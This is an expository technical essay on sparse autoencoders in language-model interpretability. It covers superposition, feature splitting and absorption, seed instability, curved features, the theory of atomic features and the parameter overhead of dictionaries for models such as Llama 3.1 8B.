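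The second row of the table shows why sparsity matters. When two features are active, each lowers the other's pre-activation by ½, so the encoder recovers both at half strength. If their strengths are unequal, the weaker feature can disappear entirely. For example, with strengths of 1 and 0.4, the latents are 0.8 and 0. A slower method could avoid this error by searching for the smallest non-negative strengths that reproduce x, which for the second row are the correct values of 1, 1 and 0. No method could recover all three features when they are active at equal strength, because their directions cancel and x is zero, as it is when no features are active.

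How rarely two features must be active together for sharing to be worthwhile depends on the alternative. Shi and colleagues consider two on-off features that share a single number, which one raises by 1 and the other lowers by 1. A ReLU decoder reads both correctly unless both are on. If each is independently on with probability *p*, the total expected squared error is 2*p*². Storing only one feature and treating the other as always absent gives an error of *p*. Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below ½, and at *p* = 0.01 its error is 50 times smaller. This requires a nonlinear decoder, because the best linear one explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

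### How many directions fit

Three directions in a plane overlap heavily, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, even random directions usually barely overlap. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d* in absolute value. For *d* = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so they are within about a degree of a right angle. Only *d* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with *d*, as Elhage and colleagues point out in support of superposition.

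Some overlap is unavoidable. A result called the Welch bound implies that among M directions in *d* dimensions, at least one pair has a cosine, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((M − d) / (d(M − 1)))

The lower bound on overlap is ½ for three directions in a plane, so the 120° arrangement is the best possible. For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.015, almost the same as the typical overlap between random directions. A careful arrangement could avoid the largest overlaps that occur by chance, but it could hardly reduce the typical overlap.

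Small overlaps add up when many features are active. Suppose 100 features are active at strength 1, and each overlaps by about 1/64 with a latent whose own feature is absent. If the overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel and add up to about √100/64, or 0.16, which a modest threshold would remove. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to about 100/64, or 1.6, which is more than the latent would receive from its own feature.

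Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, can be used to estimate how large *d* has to be. If *d* is of the order of K log(M/K), M directions can be arranged so that every combination of up to K active features can be recovered exactly. For a million features with 100 active, K log(M/K) is about 920. The true requirement is some constant multiple of this, so a vector with a few thousand numbers could plausibly hold a million features.

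That guarantee assumes searching all the strengths that reproduce x for those with the smallest total, but a sparse autoencoder computes each latent in one step. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that if a linear readout has to work for every combination of K features, *d* must grow almost as fast as K². The same-sign case above shows roughly why. To keep the total interference from K features below a limit ε, each overlap has to be below about ε/K. Since overlaps are around 1/√*d*, *d* has to be around K²/ε². They also show that adding an offset and an activation function to the readout, as a sparse autoencoder does, makes little difference.

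With 100 active features, K² is 10,000 before any logarithms or constants, so a vector could hold features that no one-step encoder can read reliably, however many latents it has. This may matter less in practice, because the result covers the worst combinations of features, which ordinary text may rarely produce. The target model's next layer also has to read features in one step, so an encoder should be able to read the features that layer uses directly.

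Even then, the encoder will misjudge the features' strengths. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, analysed the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition* for very large numbers of independent, equally common features. A negative offset followed by ReLU removes most of the interference from inactive features. The interference in active features remains, and the decoder cannot separate it from real differences in strength. Cowsik and colleagues found that no activation function that handles each feature separately, or only selects among them, can improve on ReLU's error by more than a constant factor. This limit applies to gated and TopK autoencoders.

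### Why principal component analysis stops at d

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older way of finding directions in data. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then repeats the search among directions perpendicular to those already found. A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so PCA can never return more than *d*, no matter how many features the data contain. Sharkey and colleagues give this limit as a key reason such methods have fallen behind sparse dictionaries.

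The three features in a plane show that PCA can fail to find even as many features as it has directions. If the features are equally common and equally strong, and never occur together, the data vary by the same amount in every direction. The variance then gives no basis for choosing one pair of perpendicular axes over another, and no such pair lines up with more than one of the features.

Adding latents gets past the limit only when the autoencoder has to reconstruct each vector from a few of them. Without a nonlinear step, an autoencoder's best solution is closely related to PCA, and once it has *d* latents it can copy its input, so more latents would add nothing.

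### Counting the features

The geometry shows only that a model can have more features than dimensions. One argument that it does comes from how much models know. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), observed that a dictionary with about 13 million working latents had some for San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, and inferred that the model had at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary had found.

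This is suggestive, but it counts things the model can tell apart, and each of these need not have its own feature. A few dozen attributes can distinguish thousands of places. The premise that M exceeds *d* is therefore plausible but unproven, and the evidence that many single neurons are readable counts somewhat against it.

Combinations of attributes are also a problem for the idea that an activation vector is the sum of all the model's features. A model might store 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space, where the dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. The elephant direction is then a particular mixture of attributes. Some parts of the model read this direction to retrieve facts about elephants, and others read the size direction, perhaps for houses as well as animals. The model uses all 1,050 directions as features. But the sum over the animals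 present already equals the activation vector, as does the sum over their attributes. Adding both gives a vector twice as long as the real one.

A dictionary could list all 1,050 directions and give each one half its strength. The reconstruction would be correct, but the latents' activities would no longer match the quantities the model uses. A part of the model that uses only "elephant" would seem to depend on one animal latent and 50 attribute latents.

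The animals could be treated as bundles of attributes, so that the dictionary contains only the 50 attributes, which can vary freely. It would then have no more latents than dimensions, but every stored fact about elephants would seem to involve all 50 attributes. Sparse training would instead favour a dictionary of animals, because one active animal is sparser than 50 active attributes, but this would make the parts of the model that read size hard to follow. The example is hypothetical and may not describe real models, but it shows that every feature can be a direction without the features forming a dictionary, a problem that extra width would not solve.

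The premise that few features are active at once may also have exceptions. In *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) examined the part of the activations that autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Much of it was linearly predictable, and autoencoders reconstructed largely the same tokens badly at every dictionary size and sparsity. Engels suggests that some regions of activation space hold dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. If so, widening a sparse dictionary is the wrong way to reduce that part of the error.

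### Features with more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenge the idea of one direction per feature more directly in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped autoencoder latents with similar directions and looked at what each group reconstructed on its own. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. By editing activations, the team gathered evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to count forward through days and months.

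Any two-dimensional feature can be written as two one-dimensional ones, so the team needed a test for when that split is artificial. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, because they could vary independently. A position on a circle is irreducible, because knowing its horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one.

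The dictionary must still be wide if some features are circular. Engels and colleagues hypothesize that an activation vector is still a sum drawn from far more than *d* features, but that each feature occupies a small subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. If anything, such features need more latents, because two latents with non-negative activities cover only a wedge of a plane, and a full circle takes at least three. *Circuits Updates* similarly argues that the important property of features is that they add together and scale with intensity, and that most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions.

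An autoencoder can use many latents for a single feature. Every point on a circle has its own direction, so a circular feature has infinitely many directions that a latent could represent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a single circle. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into smaller and smaller arcs. The loss kept falling slightly until the autoencoders had dozens of latents, although the feature was two-dimensional.

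A wider dictionary may split a common feature more finely instead of representing rarer features. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a dictionary with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features because most of the other latents went to a single continuous feature. They do not know whether this happens in real models. When their artificial features varied in strength as well as direction, the autoencoders stopped splitting them early, and features in language models may well vary this way.

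A sparse autoencoder could represent a curved feature with a small group of latents that always fire together, or with many latents that each cover one stretch of it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders trained on language models mix the two, and that the feature's shape is rarely visible in any single latent. Curvature may also limit how much extra width helps. In tests on 150 artificial surfaces, *The Geometric Wall* (2026) found that a surface's number of dimensions governed how quickly reconstruction improved with width, while its curvature governed the error that remained in the widest dictionaries.

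The best-known circle, the days of the week, may not be continuous. Olah had suggested that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence of a continuous feature. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran essentially this test on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time moved a day's position round the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

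Gupta and colleagues also wrote sentences that expressed doubt between two days. The activations mostly stayed close to one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring, much as a one-dimensional feature would if it weakened. On this evidence, the days of the week are seven separate directions that share a plane, and a dictionary with one latent per day would describe them well. A threshold could stop each latent from activating on neighbouring days, since their directions have a cosine of only about 0.5 to 0.7 within that plane.

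This means the simple picture still holds for weekdays, but it may not hold for other features. Separate states are unsurprising when there are only seven days to represent, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested a concept that varies continuously, such as colour.

### Sparse is not the same as readable

The last premise is about readability, but training rewards sparsity, and a dictionary can be sparse without being readable. Sharkey and colleagues mention an extreme case, a dictionary with one latent for every data point. Each latent's direction is one of the activation vectors in the training set, so exactly one latent fires on each token and the reconstruction is perfect. This dictionary has the best possible scores for sparsity and accuracy on its training data, but it explains nothing, because each latent only identifies one data point. For the largest training sets in *Gemma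 Scope*, it would have 16 billion latents.

Nobody trains dictionaries that wide, and such a lookup table would do badly on new text, where few vectors match a stored one. It would also fail a test that counts the length of the dictionary as well as the codes, since the dictionary would be as long as the data. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that this combined length might be a better training target than sparsity. Still, a lower error at the same L0 is not enough to justify a wider dictionary, because error on the training data keeps falling as the dictionary widens, until the dictionary becomes a lookup table.

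Some theory still supports sparsity. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that if activations are exact sparse sums of features, and the features occur in varied enough combinations, no other exact dictionary can use fewer active latents. Any smaller exact dictionary needs at least twice as many active latents on some inputs. The theorem covers only dictionaries whose directions are well separated, which excludes the lookup table because it has many near-duplicates. It also assumes that an exact sparse description exists, which critics of the method doubt.

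### Which "must" survives

Reconstruction alone does not require a wide dictionary, since *d* directions with positive and negative strengths can rebuild any activation vector. Searching for a single named concept does not require one either, since it needs only one direction. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are features can still be useful, because under suitable conditions it finds the most common features.

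A more ambitious aim is to have a separate latent for every feature the model represents. If there are more features than the activation vector has dimensions, this requires a dictionary wider than the vector. The requirement follows from counting alone, so it holds despite circular features and the weaknesses of sparsity. How much wider the dictionary should be is unclear, because nobody knows M, the number of features. The width that reconstructs best is a poor guide to M, since some of the latents may represent parts of the same continuous feature.

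A dictionary can also be wider than the activation vector without having more parameters than the layer it explains. An autoencoder with slightly more latents than the residual stream has dimensions satisfies *m* > *d*, yet has fewer parameters than a typical MLP layer in the same model. Sharkey and colleagues note that sparse dictionaries typically do have more parameters than the layer they explain. This is because researchers choose expansion factors far above 1, and they need to justify that choice with evidence about what the additional latents capture.

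## What a larger dictionary finds

A latent added to a dictionary may represent a concept that was missing, or a narrower version of one that already had a latent. There are examples of both in the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a fitted compute law to decide how long to train the largest. All three had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance.

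| Latents | Dead | Working latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many working latents. Some of the additional latents represent finer distinctions, as with San Francisco. Others seem to be new. For example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of latents about earthquakes, but none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary is related to earthquakes.

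### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether particular concepts had their own latents. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active latents on the last token and had Claude describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. Wider dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the widest missed many. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

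Concepts that appear more often in text were generally more likely to have a latent, and frequency largely determined which ones did. The team tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each category, and counted how often each name occurred in data similar to the autoencoders' training data. Common names nearly always had a latent, while rare ones seldom did. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, that frequency is a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

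If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens will get its own latent only in a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The training data would also have to grow in proportion to the number of latents if learning each latent takes a fixed number of examples of its concept.

A concept without its own latent may still be represented in the reconstruction by a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If the missing boroughs are represented this way, a wider dictionary would give them their own latents but add little information.

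### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary gets wider, which is what happened with San Francisco. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using a simpler concept, the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is known for every token. They used the public *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 65,536 latents.

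In one dictionary, they found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a small l. To detect such splits automatically, they trained a classifier on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the classifier's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by more than 0.03, they counted it as a split. The score for L jumped when they added the second latent, while the score for N hardly changed. Splits were more common in dictionaries with a lower L0.

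This kind of splitting does little harm, because a researcher who wants every word starting with L can combine the two latents. But the split uses up width without adding a concept.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice. One latent in a 16,384-latent dictionary seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A second latent fires on variants of "short", and its direction includes a small "starts with S" component. That component is about a fifth as large as the first latent's, but the second latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

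To test whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off the "short" latent affected the answer far more than switching off any other. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's direction, switching off that latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model represents the fact that "short" starts with S, but anyone watching the "starts with S" latent would miss it.

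The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and are both present with strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct them perfectly, with an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them does too, with an activation of √2 and a penalty of only 1.41λ. Merging them loses no accuracy because "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

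To measure how often absorption happens, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a token's first letter from the whole activation vector. They looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's latents. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and was aligned with the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

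The absorption rate was higher in dictionaries that were wider or had a lower L0, and some absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including ReLU and TopK ones for other models. The measured rates are probably too low, since the method misses cases where several latents absorb a feature together or the main latent still fires weakly. The method also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another token. Widening a dictionary can therefore add specific latents while making the general ones less reliable.

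### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary width gives a canonical set of latents, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no latent can be broken down further). They trained eight dictionaries, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents, on GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

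Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the dictionary now represents the same thing twice, and the new latent should replace an old one. Testing every combination would take too long, so the team used the cosine similarity between latents' directions as a guide. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary usually lowered the error, while more similar ones usually raised it.

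By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure" and has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the closest latents in the smallest dictionary. Adding all the new latents to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. At this scale, a large part of the extra width captured information that the smallest dictionary had missed.

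Widening the dictionary helped less as it grew. Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 lowered the squared error by 18%, while doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 lowered it by 6%. L0 rose slightly in both cases, so these figures somewhat overstate the effect of width.

Stitching also showed that some latents in larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that they combined those smaller-dictionary latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a latent for every coloured shape, so it needs only one active latent. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it contains no new concepts and no longer has a latent for "blue".

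To look for such combinations in GPT-2, the team trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary. It used about four latents to reconstruct each direction. It reconstructed the direction for Albert Einstein from latents for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second autoencoder's latents also resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of similar width.

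This is good evidence that many latents in a wide dictionary share simpler components, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of them. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and some of the remaining 45% could be specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues also studied only two models and none of the widest dictionaries. They conclude that researchers should try several widths and choose one that suits the task. In their tests, the width at which a single latent best predicted a concept varied across datasets.

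### Changing only the random seed

Dictionaries of the same width can also differ. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

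The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the team used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other and maximises the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it once for the encoder and once for the decoder, and counted a latent as shared if both runs paired it with the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents, trained with different seeds on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

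Many of the unmatched latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. The most similar latent in the other dictionary was almost unrelated to it. A single training run therefore misses concepts that another run of the same width would find.

The overlap fell as dictionaries grew wider and rose with longer training. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty also overlapped more than TopK ones. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width. Their dictionaries used the L1 penalty, many were narrower, and the team compared only decoder directions.

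Later work suggests that much of the disagreement concerns less important latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower firing rate.

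Together, the unstable latents occupied a smaller part of activation space than the stable ones, and this part was much the same from seed to seed, so they were not random noise. Different runs seem to divide the same region in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues initialized a new autoencoder with stable latents collected from several runs, and after brief tuning it reached nearly the usual explained variance.

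Too little training data is another possible cause. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents strictly matched the larger run after 5 million tokens, rising to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run at 5 million tokens, so it is a poor indicator of whether individual latents are still changing. Wide dictionaries may need more data before separate runs agree, because they have more rare latents, which activate on few training examples.

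### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed set of features could exist even though dictionaries vary this much. They assume that a model has M feature directions, which they call atoms, and that each of its representations is an exact sum of at most K atoms, each with a non-negative strength. They also require the atoms to be separated well enough that different combinations of K atoms give clearly different vectors.

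Under the conditions described earlier, their uniqueness theorem rules out a sparser exact dictionary. It also implies that any exact dictionary with M directions and at most K active per input is the atomic one, apart from the order of its entries.

Real dictionaries are neither exact nor large enough to hold every atom, so the theory also needs what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, with the atoms in order from most to least common. For a dictionary of m latents, the total frequency of the atoms it has no room for is

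T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

The theorem guarantees that the dictionary contains a close match for atom i whenever pᵢ ≥ C × T(m), where the constant C does not depend on m or M. T(m) shrinks as m grows, so more atoms qualify, and a wider dictionary should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. This requires that the dictionary uses the right K, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that no atom always occurs with another.

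Intuitively, merged concepts are inefficient. A single latent for "tree beside a pavement" saves space if the two usually appear together, but describing a tree on its own then requires another latent to cancel out the pavement. Separate latents for trees and pavements can describe every case without this correction.

The guarantee is numerically weak. If the frequency of atom i is proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers only about the √m most common atoms. For 131,072 latents, that is around 360 atoms, before allowing for C. In simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share, so they can probably recover more than the theorem guarantees.

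Hierarchies break the assumption that atoms can occur separately. In the paper's example, a dog is always a pet. A further theorem shows that, for a family of one parent and two children, a large enough dictionary will have a latent for each of the three atoms that fires in the same cases as that atom, although its direction may differ.

This gives a different account of feature splitting. A dictionary with only one latent to cover pets, dogs and cats has a general "pet" latent. With two latents, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires for all pets. With three latents, it can have separate ones for "pet", "dog" and "cat". On this view, splitting is a middle stage, and the general latent should return when the dictionary is wide enough.

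### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector so that software can compare texts by meaning. They used 90 million texts and trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents.

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so widening a dictionary does not break up all the common latents. But these are about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary. We can infer little from this about whether the other 98% are atoms, combinations or fragments.

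The second test compared 16,384-latent dictionaries trained on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and another without it. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in the other dictionary. For principal component analysis, the median share was 1% and the highest was 15%. The shared latents tended to be common in both collections, as the theory predicts.

In the third test, the team looked for known hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species. On average, the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents recovered every level best. The largest Gemini dictionary had both general and specific latents, such as "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". Some general latents disappeared as dictionary size increased, then came back at larger sizes. At 512 latents, one latent for words starting with "a" fired on 96% of those starting with "ab". The closest equivalent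 fired on 24% of them at 2,048 latents and 95% at 131,072.

That return is weaker evidence for width because the team also raised the number of active latents (L0), from 32 in the narrow dictionaries to 128 in the widest. When they gave the narrow dictionaries as many active latents as the widest, the dip disappeared. Splitting may come mainly from too low an L0, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work would suggest. This result supports the idea that general latents can survive, but it does not show that widening alone restores them.

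The tests also leave out residual streams, where researchers most often use sparse autoencoders. An embedding summarises a whole text, while a residual stream holds what the model needs at one token, including information for predicting the next one. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step. Until someone tests them, the absorption and seed results from language models remain the more direct evidence about residual-stream dictionaries.

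### Latents spent on curved features

The atomic theory assumes that each feature is a single direction. To work out how many latents curved features, or manifolds, could use up, Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of sharing out latents. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on that feature. When every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and the best use of m latents is to cover the m most common features. This matches the link between frequency and coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet. With a common curved feature, the small gain from yet another latent can outweigh the benefit of a first latent for a rare feature.

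Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature is proportional to n^−β when n latents represent it. The number of features found then grows in proportion to the dictionary's width, m, if β is larger than α, but only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features.

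Nobody knows either rate for a real model. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on artificial hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to cause the problem. But for features that also varied in strength, the splitting stopped after about two latents per dimension. They consider this the strongest argument that real autoencoders avoid the problem.

Their estimates of α are less useful. In two *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, firing frequency fell with rank at exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But their own formula gives the exponent as 1 + α, which would make α negative and point towards the harmless case. Splitting and absorption also distort the firing frequencies, which makes these frequencies a poor guide to the features themselves.

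A more direct check is to look for latents that point in nearly the same direction, since latents that divide up a simple curved surface should have very close neighbours. Few latents in the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had them. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the dictionary the team examined closely, those neighbours were all dead. An autoencoder for the image classifier InceptionV1 had many more near-duplicates, but these may be copies of the same latent.

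The Claude 3 Sonnet results are also evidence against the worst case. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the number of concepts more common than some frequency p is proportional to 1/p. The frequency a concept needed to get a latent was inversely proportional to the number of working latents, so the number of concepts found probably grew at about the same rate as the number of working latents. If a few curved features had taken most of the new latents, the number of concepts found would have grown more slowly. This argument rests on only three dictionaries and on concepts with one-word names. It also does not rule out that a constant share of latents, even a large one, goes to fragments.

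### What would decide between the views

The existing results are hard to combine because they come from different models, designs and values of L0. A decisive experiment would train dictionaries with a wide range of widths on the residual stream of one language model, using several seeds at each width. It would also need a high enough L0 and more training data for wider dictionaries, since too low an L0 or too little data can make latents look unstable.

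If the atomic theory is right, the number of latents that reappear across both seeds and widths should keep growing as dictionaries get larger. This can happen even if their share falls, since 30% of 131,072 latents is more than 42% of 32,768. General latents should also fire on nearly all the cases they describe, including those that more specific latents cover. If there is no fixed set of features, common latents should continue to differ between runs even with ample data and a suitable L0. If curved features take up most of the width, new latents should cluster near existing directions while coverage of rare concepts falls behind.

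The experiment would need a large list of concepts with known frequencies, including more than one-word names, and an estimate of the right L0 that does not depend on the outcome. Without these, a supporter of the atomic theory could blame any failure on the wrong L0 or on a dictionary that was still too small.

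## How many parameters the autoencoders need

Nobody knows how wide a dictionary has to be, but once researchers choose a width, they can easily calculate the number of parameters. That number matters mainly relative to the size of the target model. The parameter overhead is the number of parameters in the autoencoders divided by the number in the layer or model they explain.

### The break-even point

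An autoencoder's two matrices, W_enc and W_dec, have *md* entries each, and its offsets add *m* and *d* more. The total is

2md + m + d

For 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, where *d* is 2,304, this comes to 75.5 million parameters. The offsets account for less than 0.03% of them. JumpReLU's thresholds and the extra terms in the Gated design are also negligible, since they add only one or two numbers per latent. Without these small terms, an autoencoder of width *m* = R*d* has about 2R*d*² parameters.

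The size of a transformer layer also depends on *d*². In the standard design, attention has four matrices with *d* rows and *d* columns, which makes 4*d*² parameters. The MLP has 4*d* neurons, each with *d* incoming and *d* outgoing weights, which makes 8*d*². The layer therefore has about 12*d*² parameters, and the overhead of one autoencoder is

2Rd² ÷ 12d² = R/6

An autoencoder has more parameters than the layer once R exceeds 6. Each latent needs *d* numbers to detect its pattern and *d* more for its direction, as many as a neuron in a standard MLP. An autoencoder is therefore as large as an MLP with *m* neurons, while a whole layer, including attention, is as large as an MLP with 6*d* neurons.

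The break-even point depends on which activations the autoencoder reads. An MLP has 4*d* neurons, so at the same R an autoencoder trained on them has four times as many latents as one trained on *d* numbers, and each latent needs four times as many parameters. The total is 32R*d*², or 4R times the size of the MLP. The widest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on their 512 neurons had an R of 256 and 134 million parameters, about 1,000 times as many as the MLP. Later suites mostly read the MLP's output, which has only *d* numbers.

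The overhead also depends on how much of the model the autoencoders cover. In a model with L identical layers, a single autoencoder at one layer has R/(6L) times as many parameters as all the layers together. With one autoencoder per layer, the overhead is R/6. Many suites have three per layer, for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. If each of these vectors has *d* numbers, the overhead is R/2, so the autoencoders have more parameters than the model's layers once R exceeds 2.

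### Llama 3.1 8B

Real layers differ somewhat from the standard design. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and a *d* of 4,096. Its 32 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, so two of the four attention matrices are a quarter of the usual size, and attention has 42 million parameters. The MLP has 14,336 neurons, which is 3.5 times *d*. Each neuron has three sets of weights instead of the standard two, because a second incoming set controls how much of the neuron's signal gets through. The MLP therefore has 176 million parameters, and the whole layer has 218 million, or 13*d*², so the break-even R is 6.5.

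*Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) trained dictionaries with 32,768 and 131,072 latents on this model, giving R values of 8 and 32.

| Autoencoders | 32,768 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|
| One, at one layer | 268 million (1.2 times the layer) | 1.07 billion (4.9 times the layer) |
| One at each of the 32 layers | 8.6 billion (1.1 times the model) | 34 billion (4.3 times the model) |
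| Three at each layer | 26 billion (3.2 times the model) | 103 billion (13 times the model) |

The overhead is a little lower for the whole model than for a single layer because about a billion of the model's parameters are outside the layers, in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

A single dictionary can approach the size of the whole model. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries with 1,048,576 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, where *d* is 3,584. Each dictionary has 7.5 billion parameters, about 38 times as many as the model's average layer and about 90% as many as all 42 layers together. One dictionary of this width for every layer would bring the total to about 316 billion parameters.

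The widest dictionaries for language models are harder to compare with the models they read because Anthropic and OpenAI have not published *d* for Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. By the formula, the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has 33.6 million latents and covers one layer, needs 67 billion parameters for every 1,000 numbers in the model's activation vector.

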